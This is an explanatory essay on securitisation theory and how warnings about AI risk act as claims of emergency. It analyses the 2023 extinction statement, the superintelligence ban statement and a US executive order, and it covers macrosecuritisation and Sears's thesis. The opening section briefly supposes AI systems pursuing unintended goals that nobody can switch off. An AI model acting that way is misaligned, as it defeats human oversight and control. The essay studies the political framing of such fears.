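# Securitisation of AI risk: how warnings about AI become claims of emergency, and how to analyse them

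## What it means to turn a risk into a security matter

In the study of international relations, securitisation is the process by which people come to accept that an issue threatens survival and therefore accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow. A group of scholars in Copenhagen developed the concept between the late 1980s and 1998, and researchers have since applied it to migration, drugs, epidemics, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence. It is unrelated to securitisation in finance, which means bundling loans into tradable securities.

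An existential risk is one that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. People who think AI poses such a risk mostly have one of two dangers in mind: systems more capable than humans that pursue goals nobody intended and that nobody can switch off, or humans who use AI to do something catastrophic, such as designing a pandemic pathogen. Some of the most prominent warnings come from the firms that build the technology. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is partly because the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about the danger before they had anything to sell, and reasoned that if somebody was going to build such systems, it should be people who took the danger seriously. Critics point to commercial interests. They argue that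 warning about a product's power also advertises it, and that strict rules may hurt small rivals more than large firms. Both explanations can be true, and a student of securitisation can start work without choosing between them.

### Speech acts

The theory starts from the observation that some sentences perform an action instead of describing something. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin made this point in lectures in 1955, later published as *How to Do Things with Words*. Two of his examples, which Baele and Thomson repeat in their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, are "I do" at a wedding and "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will. Neither sentence is true or false, but each creates something, a marriage or a bequest. This works only if the right people carry out the procedure correctly in the right circumstances, so a wedding guest who says "I do" does not get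 married. Austin called such requirements felicity conditions.

He also separated three things that a speaker does at once. Suppose somebody tells a skater that the ice is thin. Saying those words, with their meaning, is the locutionary act. The warning given in saying them is the illocutionary act. If the skater takes fright and turns back, bringing this about by speaking is the perlocutionary act. The main dispute among securitisation theorists is about whether the illocutionary or the perlocutionary act matters.

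Ole Wæver, a researcher at Copenhagen's peace research institute, applied Austin's idea to security, first in a 1989 working paper and then in a better-known 1995 chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*. The Cold War was ending, and many of his colleagues wanted to extend the word "security" from armies to poverty, migration and the environment. In the chapter, Wæver objected that this expansion had no natural limit and that the word would eventually cover the whole political agenda. He argued instead that something becomes a security problem when elites with the standing to do so declare it one. When a representative of the state says "security", Wæver wrote, "the utterance itself is the act", and the speaker thereby claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block the development.

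Wæver compares invoking security to raising a bet, because a government that does so and fails puts its own authority in doubt. His example is Eastern Europe. For decades the communist regimes had treated pressure for change as a threat to the system's survival, which gave them a justification for crushing it. By 1989, on his account, the elites no longer believed their own story, and nobody would issue the call to order. The speech act failed, and the regimes collapsed from the centre.

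Austin assessed performative sentences by their felicity conditions, which determine whether they succeed as acts, rather than by whether they are true. Stritzel's *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007) applies this to security studies, where the analyst asks what happens when someone declares a threat instead of whether the threat exists. The theory is therefore neutral on whether a threat is real, and calling the 2023 extinction statement a securitising move does not imply that it is exaggerated.

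A securitised threat may still be real, though phrases common in the field suggest otherwise. Baele and Thomson quote a short definition of securitisation as the "linguistic manufacture of threats", which sounds as if the threats were fake. A favourite illustration, repeated in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), is that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet only terrorism has served to justify suspended civil rights, mass surveillance and war. The comparison is good evidence that the size of a danger does not determine how politics treats it, but it is no evidence that terrorists are harmless.

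### The parts of the model

Wæver and his colleagues Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full model in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach became known as the Copenhagen School. The model has a few parts, and the first coronavirus lockdown in England illustrates all of them.

On 23 March 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said on television that the virus was the biggest threat the country had faced for decades, and told people to stay at home. Johnson was the securitising actor, the person or body that makes the claim. Officials, lobbyists and pressure groups can also be securitising actors. The virus was the threat, which some writers call the "referent subject". That term is easily confused with the referent object, which is the thing in danger. Johnson's referent object was the lives of the British people and, closely tied to them,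 the National Health Service, which he warned would be unable to cope.

The extraordinary measures were the order to stay at home, the closing of most shops and a ban on public gatherings of more than two people, with police to enforce them. The procedure was also unusual, because ministers put the regulations into force on 26 March without a prior vote, and the House of Commons did not approve them until May. The audience is the people whose agreement the actor needs. Here that meant at least the public and members of parliament. No police force could have kept tens of millions of unwilling people indoors, and members of parliament could have revolted, but neither group revolted.

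In 1995 Wæver held that the concept of security refers to the state, and that its history is one of contests between wills, in which one party tries to override the sovereignty of another. This was one of his reasons for doubting that the environment was a security matter, since pollution is seldom deliberate. The lockdown would have been hard to fit into this account, because a virus has no intentions either. The 1998 book allows for securitisation in five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental), and the referent object may be an industry, a religious community, the planetary climate or a single local species. AI requires this wider version, because the people who warn of extinction usually name humanity as the thing in danger (a case that theorists call macrosecuritisation), and many of them fear an accident more than an enemy.

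A referent object that large calls for some caution. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, observes that speakers often present suicide terrorism as a "global" threat, although it worries some populations far more than others. The introduction recommends asking in each case who is speaking, whose security is at issue, and what is said to threaten it.

### From ordinary politics to emergency

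The 1998 model places every issue on a scale from non-political to politicised to securitised. A non-political issue is one that the state does not deal with and the public does not debate. A politicised issue is part of public policy, so governments make decisions about it and spend money on it, and opponents can object. A securitised issue has moved beyond the established rules, on the ground that there will be no later chance to put things right.

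Respiratory viruses have occupied every position on the scale from non-politicised to securitised. The common cold is not a political issue. Seasonal influenza is quietly politicised, with health ministries buying vaccine and committees arguing over who should get it first. The coronavirus was securitised in March 2020. In February 2022 the government ended the last domestic legal restrictions in England, and the disease went back to being a matter of vaccine budgets and hospital waiting lists. Theorists call this return desecuritisation, and Wæver generally preferred it to securitisation for moral reasons.

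Johnson's broadcast was only a securitising move, or an attempt at securitisation. The securitisation was complete when the audience accepted both the description of the danger and the need for the measures. In Stritzel's summary of the Copenhagen view, the effect is that people tolerate violations of rules they would otherwise have expected everyone to obey. Most political talk of emergency never gets this far. For example, a minister can make a securitising move by declaring a crisis of obesity or litter, but there is no securitisation if people still expect the usual rules to be followed.

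It is not always clear whether an audience has accepted a claim. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, criticise the 1998 book for being vague about how an analyst can recognise acceptance, and they point to cases where different audiences disagree. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough to go to war.

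### What makes a move more likely to succeed

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde name three facilitating conditions, which Stritzel sets out in order:

1. The claim follows the grammar of security. The speaker presents the matter as one of survival, as urgent, and as prior to all other business. (This grammar has a threat-based and a risk-based form.)
2. The speaker holds a position of authority in relation to the audience, which makes acceptance more likely.
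3. The alleged threat has features that help the claim along. It is easier to alarm people about tanks or poisoned water, which they already fear, than about something they have never seen.

Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, divides facilitating conditions into internal ones, which concern wording, and external ones, which concern the social setting. He also warns against confusing them with Austin's felicity conditions. Facilitating conditions only make an act more or less likely to succeed, whereas without felicity conditions there is no act at all, as when a wedding guest pronounces the couple married.

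Johnson's warning about Covid-19 in March 2020 had a good chance of being accepted as a claim of emergency. He spoke as head of the government, his chief medical and scientific advisers backed him, and the public had spent weeks watching footage from overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy. AI developers are less well placed. Their warnings of extinction fit the grammar of security, since extinction is by definition a matter of survival, but their authority is open to dispute because they have expertise and no public office. The threat itself is even harder to establish because no AI system has caused a catastrophe on anything like the scale of the pandemic. Speakers therefore tend to compare AI to dangers that people already fear, as the signatories of the 2023 statement did with pandemics and nuclear war.

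### Philosophical and sociological readings

Theorists disagree about where the force of a securitising move comes from. Vuori describes two camps, the philosophical and the sociological.

Wæver and Vuori take the philosophical reading, which studies the illocutionary act, meaning what the speaker does in speaking. Vuori explains it with a formula from the philosopher John Searle: X counts as Y in context C. Printed paper, for example, counts as money in a given economy. In the same way, an epidemic can count as a security matter in a given state, which gives ministers new permissions and citizens new duties. Vuori contrasts this with deterrence, because conventions can change the status of an issue, as a declaration of war plainly does, but they cannot make an enemy afraid enough to hold back.

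He also argues that even a failed move changes the situation. The speaker has taken on a commitment, and everyone has now heard emergency treatment raised as a possibility. If the audience decides that the speaker was insincere, it may assume the same next time.

The sociological reading, which owes most to Thierry Balzacq, emphasises the perlocutionary side of securitisation, meaning the effect speakers have on their listeners. Because the same words can succeed in one country and fail in another, Balzacq treats securitisation as a strategic practice whose outcome depends on the circumstances, what the audience is already disposed to believe, and how much power speaker and listener each have. Stritzel also favours this reading. He points out that a single page of the 1998 book describes securitisation both as a process of building a shared understanding and as an utterance that is itself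 the act, and he doubts that it can be both. He also wonders how useful the model of speaker and audience is under a dictator, whose listeners are in no position to refuse.

Wæver answers that if context produces securitisation, nobody in particular is responsible for it, and the analyst is left mapping every interaction in a society. Vuori adds that comparison becomes nearly impossible, because no two contexts are alike. These are fair warnings about method, but they do not show that audiences are unimportant. Vuori does not claim that they do, and he distinguishes audiences that lend moral support from audiences that can grant new powers.

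The most useful point in his article for analysing a large number of statements about AI is that a careful reader can work out from the text alone what kind of act a speaker performed and what rights the speaker claimed, but not whether the text persuaded anyone. Establishing that takes other evidence, such as votes, polls, budgets or memoirs. The text is an especially poor guide to the effect of corporate warnings, because the head of an AI company cannot suspend a rule by announcing an emergency, as a minister sometimes can, and has to get a government to do it.

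Another group, the Paris School, doubts that speeches are the right thing to study. Stuart Croft, in *European non traditional security theory*, names Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans as the chief proponents of what they call "insecuritization". They argue that security also grows out of bureaucratic routine. Officials link a police database to a welfare database, put up a fence, found a specialist agency or hold a yearly meeting of border professionals, and people eventually come to treat migration as a security problem even though no leader gave a decisive speech. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka think the Paris School overlaps with securitisation theory without being a branch of it, and that few scholars fit neatly into one camp. For AI, the routine might be an office that tests each new model for its usefulness to weapon-makers and files a classified report. A study confined to speeches and open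 letters would miss this office, because nobody there declares an emergency.

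## How to read a single warning as a call for emergency action

Short public statements are a good place to learn the method, because anybody can check an interpretation of them against the words. Researchers who apply securitisation theory share no standard procedure, a gap that gives E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* its title. The parts of the Copenhagen model do suggest a workable one. For any warning of a few sentences, an analyst can look for five things:

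1. The threat. What could happen, and what would cause it (an enemy, an accident, a slow trend)?
2. The referent object. What would people lose if it happened?
3. The urgency. Which words set a deadline, or suggest that a delay would be impossible to repair? Words about importance do not count as words about time.
4. The measure. What does the speaker want somebody to do, and would it break a rule?
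5. The addressee. Who is supposed to do it?

"The dam is cracking, and the council must get everybody out of the valley tonight" contains all five elements, but few real statements do. Where an element is missing, the analyst should record the gap and not fill it from what the speaker has said elsewhere. It also helps to decide in advance where the text begins and ends, because a signed sentence often comes with a preamble and a press release that may contain things the signatories never agreed to.

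### Three grammars

The next step is to identify the grammar, which is the kind of argument the five parts make together. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) studies 25 American texts using a scheme of three grammars. It adapts the scheme from a 2024 article by Mark Rhinard and colleagues about how countries prepare for climate change.

| | Threat-based securitisation | Risk-based securitisation | Politicisation |
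|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something valued faces direct harm that threatens its existence | Certain conditions could lead to harm to something that people can govern | The matter is one that people can measure, adapt and modify |
| Political imperative | Defend the referent object against an external threat | Govern the referent object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading the matter off against other goods |
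| Effects | Justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action, in the name of survival | Justifies precautions, including safety margins | Justifies trade-offs with other goods |

For example, when a river is about to burst its banks, threat-based securitisation makes it possible for the army to clear a town by force and breach a levee without asking the farmer whose fields will flood. Planners follow the risk-based grammar when they require every new house to stand a metre above the highest recorded flood. A council engages in ordinary politics when it compares the cost of a flood wall with the cost of a school and settles for a smaller wall.

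Olaf Corry described the risk-based grammar in a 2012 article on climate politics and called it "riskification". It deals with the conditions that make harm possible, so it doesn't require an enemy or even an existential threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say it also brings social and economic questions back into the discussion and replaces the emergency with long-term planning, like the work of the planners in the flood example, who never expect to finish.

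The boundary between risk-based securitisation and politicisation is the harder one to draw, because both treat the problem as manageable. The best test is whether the speaker is willing to bargain over safety. A safety margin is supposed to hold even when it is expensive, whereas the council that settles for half a wall has accepted less safety to save money.

In the documents they studied, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells took talk of threats and security, together with urgent calls to act, as signs of the threat-based grammar. They took references to underlying causes and everyday dangers, the vocabulary of measuring risk, and mentions of conventional regulation as signs of the risk-based grammar.

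### The extinction statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its statement in May 2023. The statement is a single 22-word sentence, short enough to analyse in full.

The statement begins with "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". The threat is extinction, which is plainly existential. The signatories do not say whose extinction they mean, but we can very safely infer that the referent object is humanity. They also do not say how AI would cause extinction, so people who fear that AI systems will escape human control could sign the same words as people who fear terrorists with access to a capable chatbot.

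"Mitigating" and "risk" are both terms from risk management, and military leaders do not describe their response to an invasion as mitigating it. To mitigate something is to make it less severe or less likely. Extinction has no degrees of severity, so here the word must mean "less likely". The signatories are asking for a lower probability of extinction, which need not be zero.

The demand, "should be a global priority", is weak. The grammatical subject of the sentence is the activity of mitigating, so nobody in particular has to do it. "Global" suggests that the demand is addressed to governments, but it could also include companies and scientists. "Priority" expresses rank, and the sentence sets no deadline with words such as "now" or "before it is too late". In the grammar of security that the Copenhagen School described, the threat comes before all other business, but the signatories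 call mitigation "a" priority, which makes it one among others.

The statement ends by listing AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". This comparison is decisive for Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who classify the statement as threat-based because it presents AI as an existential threat, calls for urgent action and goes beyond conventional risk management. Their evidence for the last point is that it puts AI next to dangers that have historically justified exceptional responses, such as nuclear war.

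The comparison to nuclear weapons and pandemics partly supports reading the warning as a call for emergency action. Governments keep much about nuclear weapons secret, and in 2020 a pandemic led governments to confine people to their homes. But governments also deal with both dangers in ordinary ways, such as stockpiling vaccines, paying for laboratories that track influenza, and negotiating arms treaties over many years. The signatories do not say which kind of response they mean.

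The classification is also hard to reconcile with how the same two researchers treat the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which scientists from China and Western countries draft joint statements. The researchers class those statements as risk-based, even though they also warn of an existential risk to humanity and, in the researchers' judgement, convey urgency. The difference is that the Dialogues propose a conventional remedy and the signatories of 2023 propose none, but proposing no remedy does not amount to asking for exceptional measures.

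The 2023 statement is better described as mixed. The danger it names fits the threat-based grammar, its vocabulary fits the risk-based one, and it proposes no measure to classify. That omission was probably useful, because heads of AI companies and people who want to close those companies can agree that the problem ranks with nuclear war, but they would not have agreed on what to do about it.

### Three texts for comparison

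The Dialogues issued statements after meetings in Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. In the passage from Beijing that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote, the source of danger is "Unsafe development, deployment, or use of AI systems". The word "unsafe" implies that these things can be done safely and that the problem lies in how people behave. The danger is "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", so the referent object, humanity, is explicit. The urgency is mild, since the scientists say the risks may arise "within our lifetimes", which for a young reader could mean sixty years.

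They also propose a remedy, technical research together with "a prudent international governance regime", which they think could mitigate "most" of the risks and would make AI's benefits possible. Mitigating most of the risks fits the risk-based grammar, since they accept that some danger will remain and ask for better management. The mention of benefits leans towards ordinary politics, where people weigh one good against another, but risk-based is still the right label. They are presumably addressing governments and researchers, because nobody else could set up such a regime or do the research.

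The public statement on superintelligence, which Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported on 22 October 2025, is almost the reverse of the 2023 statement. The Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, organised it, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes it as building on earlier open letters, including the Center's own. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 statement, the sentence proposes a measure, and a drastic one, but it contains no explicit threat, referent object or deadline. It also has no addressee, although only governments can prohibit things.

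The missing parts are in the preamble. According to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, superintelligence would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and many leading companies aim to build it in the coming decade, which supplies some urgency. The preamble then lists the concerns this has raised. It starts with people becoming economically obsolete and losing power, goes on to freedom, civil liberties, dignity, control and national security, and ends with "even potential human extinction". The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, contains much the same list in the same order. The operative sentence contains a measure but no threat, so an analyst who skips the preamble will miss half a dozen threats to several different referent objects.

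A ban seems like an emergency measure, but the signatories argue for it in terms closer to the risk-based grammar. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably require prior securitisation, and a ban goes further than such a system. The signatories, however, put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulators do when they forbid the sale of a new medicine until trials have shown that it works and is safe enough. The analogy is imperfect because drug regulators let companies develop the medicine, while the signatories want to stop development itself.

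The condition about public buy-in fits the threat-based grammar least well. A speaker who invokes an emergency typically wants to act without waiting for everyone's consent, while the signatories ask developers to wait for it. But they do not say who would measure the consensus or the buy-in, so a temporary ban could easily become permanent.

Readers tend to simplify this text. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban", although the sentence does not contain the word "global" and consists mostly of conditions for lifting the ban. The opening of Bloomberg Law's report includes the condition about scientific consensus but omits the one about the public. Both versions sound more like an emergency than the original does. An analyst should therefore work from the original wording and treat summaries, including those by supporters, as separate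 texts.

The last example is a passage from the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It calls for "addressing AI systems' most pressing security risks" and mentions biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers". The referent object is the security of the United States, and "most pressing" adds a little urgency. "Addressing" is about as vague as "mitigating", but the order also imposed specific duties, requiring developers of models above a certain threshold to report how they trained the models and how the models performed in evaluations.

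Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the order as risk-based securitisation rather than ordinary politics because it gives AI a treatment that milder risks do not get and names national security as the thing in danger. The first reason is weak, since nearly every regulated industry has rules of its own. The second is better, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also observe that reporting duties of this kind are standard in aviation and pharmaceuticals and need no securitisation, so the order is close to the boundary with politicisation.

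Side by side, the readings look like this:

| Text | Threat | Referent object | Urgency | Measure | Addressee | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction from AI, no mechanism | Humanity (implied) | None; "priority" is about rank | None beyond "mitigating" | None; "global" hints at governments | Mixed (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells: threat-based) |
| International Dialogues, Beijing passage, March 2024 | Catastrophic or existential risks from unsafe development or use | Humanity | "Within our lifetimes" | Technical research and an international governance regime | Governments and researchers (implied) | Risk-based |
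| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None explicit in the sentence; a list in the preamble | None in the sentence; several in the preamble | None in the sentence; "coming decade" in the preamble | Prohibition until two conditions hold | Governments (implied) | Risk-based, with a drastic measure |
| US executive order, passage, October 2023 | Security risks in biotechnology, cybersecurity and infrastructure | US national security | "Most pressing" | "Addressing" the risks; reporting duties elsewhere in the order | Federal agencies and developers | Risk-based, close to politicisation |

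### What the speaker is trying to do

Warnings with the same grammar can serve different purposes. The Copenhagen School mainly considered speakers who wanted to win acceptance for measures they were about to take. Vuori (2011), in *How to Do Security with Words*, a study of securitisation in China, argues that there are at least five purposes. In each case, the speaker first claims that something threatens a valued object and warns of what will happen if nobody acts, but what the speaker does next depends on the purpose.

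Suppose that several people say "The dam could fail, and hundreds would drown."

- An engineer writes it in a letter to the newspaper and urges the council to discuss the dam. She is raising an issue onto the agenda.
- The mayor says it at a public meeting and asks residents to accept a compulsory evacuation. He is legitimating future acts.
- A police officer says it at somebody's front door and requires the family to leave. This is control.
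- The government says it and declares that soldiers will shoot anyone who tampers with the sluice gates. This is deterrence.
- A year later the mayor says it to an inquiry, to explain why he had the levee blown up. He is legitimating past acts.

Control and deterrence require formal authority, so an engineer who writes to a newspaper can't order people to leave their homes. People who are raising an issue or seeking legitimacy have to give arguments, and they may fail to persuade. Legitimation after the event is prominent in Vuori's Chinese material, though it is easy to overlook in democracies, where the theory began. For example, he has analysed Deng Xiaoping's speech to the martial law troops on 9 June 1989, which justified the army's suppression of the Beijing protests five days earlier.

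The 2023 statement raises an issue onto the agenda, and the phrase "should be a global priority" makes this almost explicit. Vuori expects this kind of move from people who lack the power to carry out measures themselves, such as scholars and journalists, and he lists conditions for doing it properly. The speaker needs evidence for the claim. The hearer must be able to do what the speaker urges, and it must not be obvious that the hearer would have done it anyway. The 2023 statement is weakest on the conditions about the hearer, because it names neither an addressee nor a definite task, which makes it difficult to judge whether the hearer is able to act.

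The superintelligence statement belongs in the same category, though its demand is much stronger. The signatories cannot prohibit anything, so they are not seeking legitimacy for their own acts. One aim in the preamble is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, which makes sense for people who want politicians to take up a subject.

The executive order shows why the analyst needs to record the purpose separately. Its grammar is much like that of the Beijing passage, and both texts describe existing institutions managing a risk. But the scientists in Beijing could only recommend action to developers, while a president can require it, so the order's purpose is classed as control.

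The purpose of a warning can also change when somebody else repeats it. A minister who read out the 22-word statement of 2023 while introducing a bill to seize data centres would be using it to help legitimate a future act, or a past one if she read it out after the seizure.

Vuori leaves sincerity out of this classification on purpose, because an insincere warning is still a warning.

### Two common mistakes

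Securitisation takes more than mentioning a risk, which food labels and pension prospectuses also do. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined a speech that Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, gave in September 2024 at an event about AI and sustainable development. They classed it as politicisation rather than securitisation because they found no threatening adversary in it and nothing in need of protection.

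They are less careful with an article from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whose author rejects the idea that AI is an existential threat. They count it among pieces that still present humanity as the thing in danger. Yet in the sentence they quote, the author only wants policymakers to devise "appropriate regulations" for the "real risks" of AI applications, and does not mention humanity or call for anything beyond ordinary lawmaking. Based on that sentence alone, the author is trying to keep AI within normal politics.

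The other mistake is to conclude from the wording that a warning has worked. Vuori compares a securitising move to a punch, which can be thrown without landing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write in their introduction that an issue is securitised when its portrayal as a threat has persuaded people, but their evidence covers only what officials, experts and journalists wrote, not whether anyone was persuaded. By their definition, then, a label such as "threat-based securitisation" describes a securitising move when it is applied to a single text. A warning with all five elements may get no response, and governments may still act on one as incomplete as the 2023 statement.

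## How to tell whether humanity or a nation is said to be in danger

Suppose researchers at an American company discover that their new model can help an amateur design a deadly virus. An official trying to protect the United States may want to classify the discovery so that no rival learns of it, and to prepare vaccines before anyone else has such a model. An official trying to protect humanity has a reason to tell Beijing and Moscow immediately, because an epidemic that starts abroad would kill people everywhere. Both officials believe in the same danger and may agree about its size, but they have different referent objects.

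People who want to protect a nation usually ask for secrecy, speed and an advantage over rivals, since they expect the threat to come from other nations. Those who want to protect humanity have no foreign rival to beat, so they tend to ask every side to accept limits on condition that the others do too. There are exceptions, since governments also sign arms treaties out of self-interest, and some conquerors have claimed to act for humanity.

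Sometimes the wording shows who is said to be in danger. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), which collects statements from both countries, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, telling a Senate committee in 2023 that AI without safeguards "could be a threat to humanity as a whole". Another American text in the collection also concerns catastrophe, but it mentions risks "that could be harmful to the American public", so the danger it describes is to a nation.

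Many writers say only "we" or "our survival", which could mean a country or the species. The analyst can then look at the source of the threat, because a foreign government usually threatens particular nations, while a machine that nobody controls threatens everybody. The proposed remedy is also evidence, since a call to stay ahead of China makes sense only if China's success would be a loss for the people the writer wants to protect. If a text mentions both a nation and humanity, the most informative passage is one where their interests conflict and the writer has to put one first.

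### Securitisation above the level of the state

In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the word macrosecuritisation for cases where the referent object is larger than a state. The rest of the model stays the same.

Buzan and Wæver also explain why such cases are rare. The Copenhagen School concentrated on what it calls the middle level of world politics, where states, nations and similar groups deal with each other. Buzan and Wæver expect most securitisation there because groups of this size can easily present each other as threats, and because it is hard to find an audience for claims about a single person or the whole world. The 1998 book adds that rivalry holds such groups together. When one country arms, its neighbour feels more strongly that it is a "we", and arms in turn. Fear of a rival nation therefore tends to renew itself. Humanity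 has no such neighbour and no government to speak for it, so fear for the species depends on people continuing to make the argument.

A macrosecuritisation can also be about a threat to something smaller than humanity. During the Cold War, Western leaders spoke of a threat to the "free world", which was larger than any state but excluded about half the planet. This framing tied many smaller conflicts together and ranked them by importance. Greece and Turkey had many disputes, but both joined NATO in 1952 because they feared the Soviet Union more than each other. Some people hope that fear of AI could similarly lead the United States and China to cooperate despite their rivalry. This is difficult because AI, unlike the Soviet Union, is not an enemy state with an army.

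### Why great powers fail to protect humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto on why states often fail to act against dangers to humanity. He died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35, before he could turn it into a book. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, reprints the abstract.

Sears argues that without a world government, nobody has both the authority to declare an emergency on behalf of humanity and the means to act on it, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. He uses the term "macrosecuritisation failure" for cases where a credible speaker presents something as a threat to humanity's existence and offers a way out, but states do too little to remove the danger.

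In his account, the great powers choose between two descriptions of the same problem. He calls one humanity securitisation, in which the species is in danger and states must act together. The other is national securitisation, in which the state is in danger and must defend itself against other states. When leaders adopt the first description, consensus becomes possible. When they adopt the second, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the common threat, and each government puts its own power first. Sears names three things that influence the choice:

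- how stable the distribution of power among states is
- how much power the domestic groups promoting each description have over the government, and what their interests are
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat

He studied three cases closely: the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. The thesis also covers nuclear proliferation, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, nuclear winter, the ozone hole, global warming, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. People who know the thesis count four of these ten cases as at least partial successes: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole.

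#### Atomic energy

Physicists began the campaign for international control before the bomb was finished. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project, so that the allies could agree on controls instead of racing to build weapons. Both leaders refused, and in September they noted that somebody should make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

Two years later, international control was American policy. Advisers including Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority should run the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version. He began by saying "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", and warned that failure would make every man "the slave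 of fear". Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) takes its title from this speech. Baruch's referent object was plainly humanity, and the measure was extraordinary because the only country with the bomb was offering to give it up.

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should act first. The Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working, and Baruch insisted that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban the weapon and destroy existing bombs before settling how to check compliance. Each side proposed the order that was safer for itself. On 1 July the Americans tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In December the commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union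 and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Soviet scientists tested their own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, review the years 1944 to 1951 and find that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support. Baruch's plan for the control of atomic energy won ten votes out of twelve, but it needed the Soviet vote and did not get it.

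#### Biological weapons

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on germ weapons separately from poison gas. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without waiting for a treaty, and warned that they could cause global epidemics and harm future generations. The Soviet government had insisted on dealing with gas and germs together, but agreed in 1971 to separate them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

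The two governments reached this agreement while they had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other. INSS's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), a case study from the American National Defense University, describes germ weapons as a less familiar but equally dangerous part of the superpowers' competition. So rivalry alone does not rule out agreement. But Nixon was giving up little, which helped. Germ weapons work slowly and depend on the weather, and a country with a nuclear arsenal has good reason to keep poorer states from getting a cheap substitute. A president who cared only about American power could therefore have made the same decision.

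It is doubtful that the treaty succeeded. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his colleague, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2023) points out that the Soviet Union signed it and then cheated, building the largest biological weapons programme in history and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. The convention has no inspectors who might have caught this. Sears judges success by whether states did enough to reduce the danger, and by that standard a treaty that one superpower secretly ignored is a weak example. Belfield suggests that limits on anti-ballistic missiles are a better one.

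#### How far the cases support the thesis

A simpler explanation also fits most of these cases. Governments may cooperate when they would lose little power by it and refuse when they would lose a lot. Protecting the ozone layer meant giving up refrigerant gases, which nobody expected to decide a war, whereas giving up the atomic bomb would have meant losing the most powerful weapon ever made. If so, talk of national survival results from high stakes and does not itself cause cooperation to fail. Sears includes the distribution of power in his theory, but to separate the two explanations, one would need to find great powers that gave up a decisive military advantage because their leaders were thinking about humanity. Such a case is hard to find among his ten.

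The number of successes also depends on how the analyst divides the issues. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) concludes that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, whereas Sears lists nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter separately from nuclear weapons and so counts some successes. An analyst should therefore decide what counts as one issue before tallying outcomes.

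*Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) explains the nuclear failures differently. It argues that nuclear powers keep their weapons because being a nuclear power is part of how they see themselves, even when this endangers both their own security and humanity's. On this view, convincing a government that it shares the danger would not be enough.

### "Situational Awareness" and its critic

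In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness". He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to do AI research, that superintelligence would follow quickly, and that the American government would eventually run the work as a secret national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. He welcomed this, writing that superintelligence "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

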